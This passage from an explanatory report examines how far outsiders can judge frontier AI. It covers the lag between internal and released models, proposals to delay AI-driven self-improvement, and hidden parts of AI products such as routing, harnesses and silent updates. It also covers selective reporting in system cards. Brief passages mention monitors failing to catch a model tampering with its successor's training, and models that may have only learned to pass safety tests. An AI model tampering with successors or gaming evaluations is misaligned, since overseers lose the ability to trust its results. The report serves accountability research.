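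Brinton's figure probably understates Anthropic's lead, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and the people who trained it presumably had it sooner. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. And an average over seven months can't show whether the gap was widening.

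Mythos is good evidence that a gap existed but poorer evidence of its size. Outsiders learned of the model by accident, when Anthropic left about 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone and Fortune reported on them. Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change", according to SmarterX. The company later described Claude Opus 4.7, which it released, as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview, Tech Jack Solutions reports. A company has little reason to tell customers that they are getting its second-best model unless it's true, although the statement also advertised Mythos.

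Mills's own reporting is the most alarming evidence and the hardest to check. More than two dozen anonymous sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. With so many sources, the gap is unlikely to be an invention, and in the replies Mills quotes, the companies discuss safety and do not dispute the gap. But "far more powerful" does not specify how large it is. Some of the sources also wanted development to slow down or stop, which may have affected how they described the models. The sources said the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

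The usual lag is between a few weeks and three months, according to an informal rule of thumb that is little more than a guess, because companies rarely say when their staff began using a model. The table gives some minimum lags. Its 2022 and 2024 dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which records when outside testers became involved. Company staff must have had the models before then.

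| Model | Already in use or testing | General release | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | May 2024 | About 2 months |
| o1-preview | September 3, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 9 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late February 2026 | June 2026, as the related Fable 5 | About 3 months |

Some lags have been longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on internal deployment from the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, more than a year before making it public. It also cites an Anthropic employee who said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. There's no clear trend in so few cases. All this evidence suggests that Anthropic's internal models were typically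 about two to four months ahead of its public ones in 2026. There isn't enough public data to make an estimate for OpenAI.

### Why the same lag can hide a bigger gap

A three-month lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. If the length of task that public models can do doubles every *D* months, and internal models are always *L* months ahead, then internal models can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as public models can.

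The table gives that factor for several illustrative lags. The middle column uses the latest measured doubling time, roughly 3.6 months. The other columns use illustrative doubling times of seven and three months, although seven is close to METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2024.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
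| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 6 months | 1.81 | 3.17 | 4.00 |

When public models had a time horizon of one hour, doubling every seven months, a three-month lag put them about 21 minutes of human work behind unreleased models. With a public horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag puts them about 31 hours behind. The public would be using models that can do a week's work while the company used models that can do almost two weeks' work. Like any comparison of time horizons, this applies mainly to software and similar tasks.

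The formula also assumes that internal and public models follow the same curve. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If that uncertain estimate is right, each month of lag now contains about twice as much progress. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The gap could therefore keep growing even if Anthropic released every model as promptly as it does now.

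### Reasons to release and reasons to withhold

In 2025, when there was little public evidence of long internal deployments, Stix and colleagues argued that companies would have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do their work may earn the company more by speeding up its research than by answering customers' questions. If the first company to build human-level AI could take most of the market, it would also have reason to keep rivals from using the model or learning about it. Safe Superintelligence says that its only product will be a superintelligence, which implies that it will use every earlier model privately.

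AI researchers were divided on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies and four who had left one. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on factors such as the company and the government. The table shows how many interviews each reason came up in.

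| Reasons to withhold | Interviews | Reasons to release | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over rivals | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Customers know fields the company doesn't | 4 |
| | | Secrets will get out anyway | 3 |

A chip can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time, so companies have to choose between the two. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. A startup founder replied, in effect, that companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and can't do so without showing investors growing revenue. Several participants expected companies to compromise by selling weaker versions of their models and keeping the full ones for themselves.

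These numbers are only a rough guide to expert opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews also predate Mythos and Astra.

Events since then support both sides. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September 2026 that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Astra had raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Withholding a model therefore gives a company a real advantage, and people at OpenAI know it. Yet OpenAI released Astra, and Anthropic released Fable. So far, the companies seem to be delaying the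 release of their leading general-purpose models more than withholding them permanently.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that this will last. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building safeguards, dealing with lawyers and teaching the model to make slides. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, while using models privately would attract less attention.

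Anthropic also needs customers less than it did. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. They suggest that about a third of all Claude use is Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that over 70% of the company's computing goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. A leaked investor's letter is weak evidence for exact figures, but a change that large would make the shortage of computing a much stronger reason to withhold models.

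### Patel's alternative: release the model before using it for research

Reporting would show the public how big the gap is. Patel would rather limit the gap directly, with a rule that no model may help build its successor until it has been available to the public for at least 90 days.

Patel's proposal amends one by Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Patel would require the company to release the model during that time. Brinton had proposed a similar rule a week earlier, under which companies could use only released models for their internal research.

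Under Patel's proposal, a company could not use a model for advanced AI research until the public had a version of it. The company would not have to release every model it trains, and it could take time before a release to make the model honest and build safeguards against its use for weapons and hacking. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up.

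The obvious objection to public release is that a determined user might get past the safeguards and have the model help with a biological weapon, and the company's monitoring might miss it. Patel answers that a company with such poor control over a model should not let it build the next one, which is a more dangerous use. Monitors that can't catch a model helping to make a weapon probably can't catch it tampering with its successor's training data. In his view, before a company lets a model build its successor, it must solve all the problems it would have to solve for public release.

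That is persuasive about models that might act against their developers' wishes, but less so about obedient ones. A model that does exactly what its user asks could be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and very dangerous with millions of strangers, a few of whom want a weapon. Stopping those strangers from misusing the model is a separate problem from making it trustworthy, so the subset claim is too strong. AdamYedidia, who mostly agrees with Patel, doubts that three uneventful months of public use is good evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor.

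The rule has a big advantage over any report in informing the public, because people could test the model on their own work and independent testers could compare it with others. A company could use a model for AI research internally only after the public had used it for three months.

But the rule would not replace reports entirely. A company could still keep a private model for mathematics, finance or hacking, provided it did not use that model to build a successor. If the public version refused to do AI research, outsiders could not measure the ability that most worries the rule's supporters. Someone, perhaps evaluators embedded in the company, would also have to check which models its researchers were using.

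The rule might not slow AI progress much, either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's version with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's modelling to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Patel's version would probably cause a longer delay, because the waiting period would start only at release.

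Anthropic has volunteered for much less. It will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable, and it promises no public release in that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and calls it hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock estimate that waiting 14 days would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The commitment gives the public no information unless Anthropic announces when each wait begins.

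### What a report on unreleased models would have to disclose, and when

Under existing proposals, companies would disclose some of this information. Stix and colleagues want companies to write a system card before they deploy a model internally, and to share it with selected staff and government agencies. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new leading model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents. Under either proposal, the public might still not learn how much better the model is than the one on sale. In the 2025 interviews, five researchers clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits on what AI may do, and the most common suggestions included more visibility into internal deployments.

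To show the size of the gap, a public report would need at least the following:

- the date on which staff began using the model, and roughly how many now use it
- its results and those of the company's best public model on the same tasks, with the same harness and computing budget
- what the company uses it for, and especially how much of its AI research the model does
- which of the public version's safeguards are missing
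- any serious incidents
- who checked the report, and what kinds of information the company removed

The second item is the most important, because a score for the internal model alone can't show a gap. It is also easy for the company to produce, since it has both models and could run them on an existing test. Safeguards matter because, as Stix and colleagues point out, staff may use a version that never refuses a request, or give a model access to code and computing that customers' versions can't reach. Some of the difference between an internal and a public model may come from these differences in safeguards and access rather than from the network itself.

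The timing of a report matters as much as its contents. A system card published at launch comes too late, because the public already has the model by then. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report assessed the models the company had on July 15 and came out on November 5, sixteen weeks later. At the latest doubling time, the length of the longest tasks leading models can do would have doubled over those weeks. Because a careful review takes time, the company could publish a short notice when internal use begins, with the full assessment to follow.

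The notice needs a trigger that a company can't easily avoid. METR's chart counts from when most employees could use a model, which is sensible for research but a poor basis for a rule, because a company could give its best model to its 200 most important researchers and never reach a majority. A better trigger would be the first time the model does substantial work on another model or more than a small team uses it. Companies also produce many versions during training, so the rule would have to exempt minor ones, perhaps by requiring a new notice only when results on the chosen tasks rise by a set amount.

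To avoid spurring rivals on, the company could give governments the exact results and publish its lead only as a broad range, such as under one month, one to three months, or over three months. It should also publish an estimate of how fast models are improving, because they now improve much more in three months than they used to.

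## Testing products made of many hidden parts

Most outsiders use a released model through a product in which other software, and sometimes another model, helps produce the answer. A score for the model may therefore not reflect how well the product performs. A score for the product is more useful to its customers, but outsiders can't easily tell which parts account for it, or whether the product will still use the same parts next month.

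### What happens to one request

Suppose a bookkeeper uploads an invoice and a purchase order to a chatbot and asks whether they match.

Software first picks the model that will answer, a step called routing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna. A subscriber who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra only at the top one. When people on the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance at the top setting, ChatGPT switches them to an older model. While GPT-6.2 was rolling out, choosing "Latest" from the menu gave some subscribers GPT-6.2 and others GPT-6. A careful customer can work out most of this, but only by reading a long help page.

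Routing can make a developer's published score misleading. Suppose a developer reports that its large model gets 90% of invoices right, but the product sends 30% of them to a smaller model that gets 60% right. The product then gets 81% of invoices right (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60), so errors nearly double, from 10 in every 100 invoices to 19.

That calculation assumes the router picks requests at random. A good router would send the small model the easiest 30%. Suppose the large model's 90% average consists of 97% on those easy requests and 87% on the rest. If the small model gets 90% of the easy ones right, the product scores 0.7 × 87 + 0.3 × 90, or about 88%. But a router that moves customers to the small model when they reach a usage limit doesn't sort requests by difficulty, so its heaviest users could get correct answers only 60% of the time until the limit resets.

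The company then adds its own instructions, called a system prompt, which customers normally can't see. An instruction to keep answers short might suit most questions but reduce accuracy on an invoice with forty lines.

The model may also receive facts from its memory of earlier conversations. A note that this supplier always bills delivery separately would help, but memory also means that two customers can ask the same question and get different answers. Customers can usually turn memory off. The amount of text a model can take in also depends on the plan. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant could take in about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) on free accounts and 128,000 on the Pro plan, so a long contract might fit on the Pro plan but not on a free account.

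Search and other tools can help a model do tasks it would otherwise fail, such as reading a scanned page, but they can also spoil a test by letting the model look up the answer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, when Liu and Han (2026) first let models use the web while repairing faulty software, 71% of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix. Customers can often see that a product has searched the web, and can sometimes stop it from doing so.

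Safety filters may send the request to yet another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that if a filter flags a request about hacking, much of biology or some kinds of AI development, an Opus model usually answers instead. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. But the conversation stays on Opus until the customer switches back, so a tester who asks a hundred questions in one conversation could mostly be testing Opus. The filters also check files and search results, so an invoice for virology supplies might conceivably trigger one.

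Finally, the product limits how long the model can work. Customers can often choose a level of effort, but they rarely know how much computing each level provides.

### The app and the programming interface

Most published scores come from testing a model through its application programming interface (API), the connection other software uses, but most people use an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sending the same questions through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine tests, asked each question five times, and turned off memory and, where they could, search and other tools.

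All seven did worse in the app than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The table gives the percentage of right answers on WinoGrande, a test in which a model chooses which of two words fills a blank in a sentence. WinoGrande had the widest gap between the app and the API of the tests that measured accuracy.

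| System | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.4 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 |

Claude Haiku came last through the API but fourth in the app. Across the nine tests, the correlation between the API and app rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. So a buyer can probably trust a big lead measured through the API to hold in the app, but not a small one.

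Nobody outside the companies knows what causes the gap. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts that had circulated online to their API requests, the answers became about as inconsistent as the app's, but the gap in accuracy barely changed. Changing the settings for randomness and thinking didn't explain the gap either. The app may use a different version of the model, but the researchers had no way to check.

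The study doesn't show that apps are worse for real work. An app with search and file tools on might well beat the bare model at checking invoices. Apps can also be safer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the differences between the app and the API were much smaller, and the app behaved slightly worse.

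### The same model in different harnesses

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that it often matters more than the model on long tasks. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Scores changed by 8.5 to 13 points when they switched the harness, but by only 2.5 to 5 points when they switched the model.

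Liu and Han got nearly the opposite result. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and, unlike most earlier researchers, also repeated runs without changing anything. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. The table gives the percentage of easier tasks that four of the models solved on their first run.

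| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5 | 69.7 |

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were almost level on a leaderboard, so changing the model could make little difference. Their weakest harness could not retry after an error, and few companies would sell a harness like that. Liu and Han compared finished products and a wider range of models. A bad harness can severely limit a good model, but competent harnesses for programming seem to be mostly interchangeable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports this, since the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

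There are exceptions. OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. The harness can also affect the cost far more than the score. For some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

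There is less evidence from outside programming. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct. One Qwen model was the most compliant, at 93.6%, when the harness included a reviewer, and the least compliant, at 82.1%, when the model had to find the rules by searching. The other models' scores were close enough that the exact ranks may be due to chance, but the Qwen model's 11-point drop probably wasn't.

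*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent rankings of models are when the harness changes, on a scale where 1 means the rankings stay the same. The estimates ranged from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on a test of using websites, although the lower estimate is very uncertain and the true value could be as high as 0.58. A tester who uses only one harness therefore can't assume that the top-ranked model would also rank first in another.

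### Changes that nobody announces

A product can change after the test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine AI developers publish about changes to their models. DeepSeek used the same API name, "deepseek-chat", for ten documented releases over 19 months. Eight of the nine developers keep a public list of changes, but the lists cover new models and prices much better than changes in how existing models behave. Seven also run a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses exactly which model version the chatbot uses.

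Some changes are public. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had updated GPT-5.6 Sol inside ChatGPT to give more focused answers. But the name stayed the same, so anyone who afterward looked up a July test of "GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT" would have been reading about a slightly different product.

An AI product's behaviour can change greatly while its API name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

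Outsiders can detect some changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) checked 189 API connections every hour for more than four months. For each check, they requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens, which shift if somebody alters the model. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per connection at the prices they used. They found nine likely changes on 14 connections run by Fireworks, which hosts models for other companies to use. The method shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether the change affects anyone's work. It also doesn't work on apps, because they don't display the probabilities.

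A provider could also charge for one model and secretly supply a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain why this is hard to catch. The substitute may be a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money and gives very similar answers. The provider may also mix answers from both models, or recognise test questions and send only those to the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a way to detect several kinds of substitution, including the use of quantized copies, which tend to escape methods that identify a model by its writing habits. But an auditor needs something genuine to compare the answers with, and while anyone can run a genuine copy of an open-weight model, only Anthropic and its partners can run one of Claude.

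Little evidence exists on how often this happens in the leading apps. In August 2026 some subscribers complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, that a much smaller model was answering while the app displayed the larger one's name. An unsigned reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, said that the company had worked on the problem and that it may limit access to some models because of "account activity", but gave no details. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence, but the reply didn't deny the switching.

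A quantized copy of a model that nobody can tell from the original probably checks invoices about as well, so it matters little for a report on that task. It would be a serious problem if a provider gave testers better service than customers, which is a good reason for testers to use ordinary accounts and ordinary-looking requests.

### What developers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 leading AI agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, such as which models it uses, when it asks for approval and who has tested it. The researchers did not test the agents themselves, so the index records what companies disclose.

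Only nine of the 30 agents came with results on capability benchmarks. Four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it, and the researchers found nothing about outside testing for 23. All 30 developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The information is a year old, so some products may have better documentation now.

AI products are hard to test partly because companies keep details secret, and partly because often no single company controls all the parts. HubSpot sells an agent for office work that runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI controls the model, HubSpot supplies the software around it, and the customer writes instructions and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot can't inspect the model's inner workings, and OpenAI may never see the customer's instructions. Even if one of them honestly disclosed everything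 it knew, its statement would leave out something that affects performance.

### Three ways to deal with the hidden parts

The simplest approach is to test the whole product as a customer would. The score then reflects the effects of the router, the filters and everything else, which is what an accounts department wants to know. But the score applies only to the plan, settings and dates tested. Testing this way is also slow. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies or looking like a bot.

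Testing the model in a standard harness is better for comparing models or following progress over several years, particularly if the developer offers a named version that it promises not to change. But this method misses whatever the product adds or takes away, and the harness may suit one model better than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* therefore recommends using several harnesses to judge a model, and treating the harness as part of the system when judging a finished product.

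The third approach is to make companies list a product's parts and announce changes to them. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" covering such things as the tools, the memory and the rules for retrying. Abraham and Bucknall would tie a company's duties to what has changed:

- If the system's abilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount, the company tests it again.
- If its behaviour drifts on a large fixed set of requests, the company updates the documentation.
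- If the company changes a part, such as the router, a filter or the system prompt, it logs the change publicly within a fixed time.

Some of this is clearly practical. Replicate, another hosting company, gives each version of a model a code computed from its contents, so a tester can check later that nothing has changed. But popular harnesses get more than two updates a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite, and few readers could follow a log of them all. Publishing details of the filters could also help people get around them. And a list of parts doesn't show how well they work together, so somebody still has to test the whole product.

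None of these approaches lets an outsider divide the credit for a success among all the parts. From the 81% in the earlier example alone, a tester can't tell whether the product uses two models that score 90% and 60% or one model that scores 81%. If each answer were labeled with the model that produced it, the tester could score each model separately. Where customers can switch a part on and off, such as search, a tester can also run the same tasks both ways and measure the difference, but the result holds only for that combination of parts. OpenCode hurt one model's performance and helped another's, so no single number describes its effect in general. Customers can't switch off the router, the system prompt or most filters, so a tester needs the company's cooperation to measure what those contribute.

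For a task-level report, testing the whole product is the best of the three, because readers need to know whether the product works more than they need to know why. A notice of changes would also be valuable, even if readers learned from it only that the product had changed since it was tested.

### Permission to test

Testing a product the way customers use it may violate its terms of use. OpenAI's terms prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data" from ChatGPT, so someone who wants to test the app on 500 invoices may have to paste them in by hand or risk losing their account.

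Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers' terms restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's mention it explicitly. The other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, only forbid certain uses by competitors, which a company could stretch to cover testing. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and benchmarking was reportedly among its concerns. But OpenAI is a direct rival, and groups such as Epoch AI regularly publish test results. The legal risk is probably greater for people who automate an app or try to get past its safeguards than for those who run ordinary tests through an API.

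Researchers have asked for a safe harbor, a promise that companies won't punish people who test their systems in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one, according to Stanford HAI. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that existing protections cover traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, but not most other research on AI.

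Since then HackerOne, which connects companies with security researchers, has written a standard promise for companies to adopt, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim against them. Adoption is voluntary, so companies that don't want to be tested can decline.

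Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbor instead. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company. The ban on commercial aims could exclude Artificial Analysis, which sells its services but publishes some of the fastest independent results. Notifying the company before the test could undermine it, because the company would know which account to give its best model. Testers could avoid that by notifying the company after testing but before publishing.

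## How far companies' own reports can be relied on

When outsiders can't test something themselves, they have to learn about it from the companies, mainly through system cards. The usual complaint about these documents is that the company being examined decides which results readers see, not that it invents results.

### What a system card contains

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is a good example of a company report that deserves some trust. It covers whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, how much it could speed up AI research, how well it can hack, how it responds to harmful requests and how it behaves as an agent. It also includes embarrassing results that an advertisement would have left out. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

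Even so, Anthropic controlled nearly everything that shapes a reader's impression. It chose the tests. According to the card, Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Claude Mythos 5.1 on all the hacking tests "we report in this system card", and readers can't tell from that whether Anthropic ran others. Anthropic also chose the settings. It tested the agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, which probably made the model look less safe than the product is. Finally, it chose the comparisons, which in the card's summary are mostly with other Claude models. These show how Anthropic's models have changed but don't help a buyer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

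Model cards from different companies are hard to compare. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within about a week in early September 2026. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare these models in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and noted that companies often test different things. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions of it, or different tools or settings.

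In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

A company can also weaken a test before it writes any report. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist discusses a system card that describes running the same safety tests on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. The company then seems to release a snapshot that passes most of them. A model produced this way is bound to pass most of the tests, so its results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, since it may only have learned to pass those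 tests.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

The clearest evidence that selective reporting can distort a public score comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

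If a company tests many versions of an AI system and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing a single version gives its true score on average, but publishing the highest score from 27 equally good versions overstates their true score by about 20 points on average, because the largest of 27 random errors is typically about two standard deviations above zero. Readers who see only the published score cannot correct for this.

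Real versions of a model differ in quality, so some of the gain from testing 27 of them reflects a better model. Trying several and selling the best is also sensible product development. Continued voting after release should gradually correct a lucky score, but by then the developer has already had the launch publicity. The problem is greater for tests reported in a system card, because they might never be repeated.

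Singh and colleagues also found that access to the leaderboard's data was very uneven. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from its comparisons, while 83 open-weight models received about 30% between them. In their experiments, training on such data improved a model's results on Arena-style questions by up to 112%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, and the leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But reporting only the best of several scores tends to overstate a model's performance, whoever is right about the rest.

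### Three model reports against a checklist

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives to one another. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Usually two of the researchers judged each test separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also let the companies comment on the results.

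Taken together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. None of them met the other seven. But these totals count a criterion if any one report met it, and individual tests did much worse. Counting criteria met only partly, the best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of 19 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and OpenAI's tests ranged from eight of 22 to 11 of 20.

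OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as its earlier model o1. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one right answer per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, had both models find all the right answers to each question, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, so this wasn't concealment. But a reader of the report would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at this work than o1.

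Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, they found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison overstates how well the model did against experts. Even so, learning that the model is about as good as an expert would give a reader a very different idea of the risk than learning that it is somewhat better than the last Gemini.

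None of the reports included a sample question, fully described how the company tried to get the model's best performance, or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons, but readers couldn't tell whether answering them required simple facts or difficult planning.

Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, and other people might mark the reports differently. The reports are also about eighteen months old, and Reed and colleagues' impression was that reporting had become more detailed. But they chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report of the time was probably worse.

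### What sellers tell public buyers

System cards describe models, but a town council usually buys a product that a smaller company has built on someone else's model. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks such companies to answer 23 open-ended questions in an AI FactSheet, including how well the product performs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is based on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies.

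Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (detailed information). Sixteen of the 39 vendors earned a 3 for explaining what the product was for, but none earned a 3 for performance, and more than half got a 1. Most of the vendors with the lowest performance score named a measure of performance but gave no figure for it. One vendor that gave a figure reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not have checked the results or compared one product with another.

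Vendors had several reasons for saying so little. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so some companies treated theirs as an advertisement. One reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful, but a buyer can't tell from it whether the reports were accurate. Other vendors feared that competitors could use public records laws to get anything they told a government. Some couldn't answer questions about the model inside their product because the model's developer hadn't told them.

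These vendors volunteered for a transparency scheme, so others may well disclose less. Kuehnert and colleagues don't accuse them of bad faith, and think the form is more useful for starting a conversation than for judging a product. A buyer who reads "90% accuracy" in a FactSheet can ask the vendor what went wrong in the other 10%, or insist on a trial, but a member of the public can't.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

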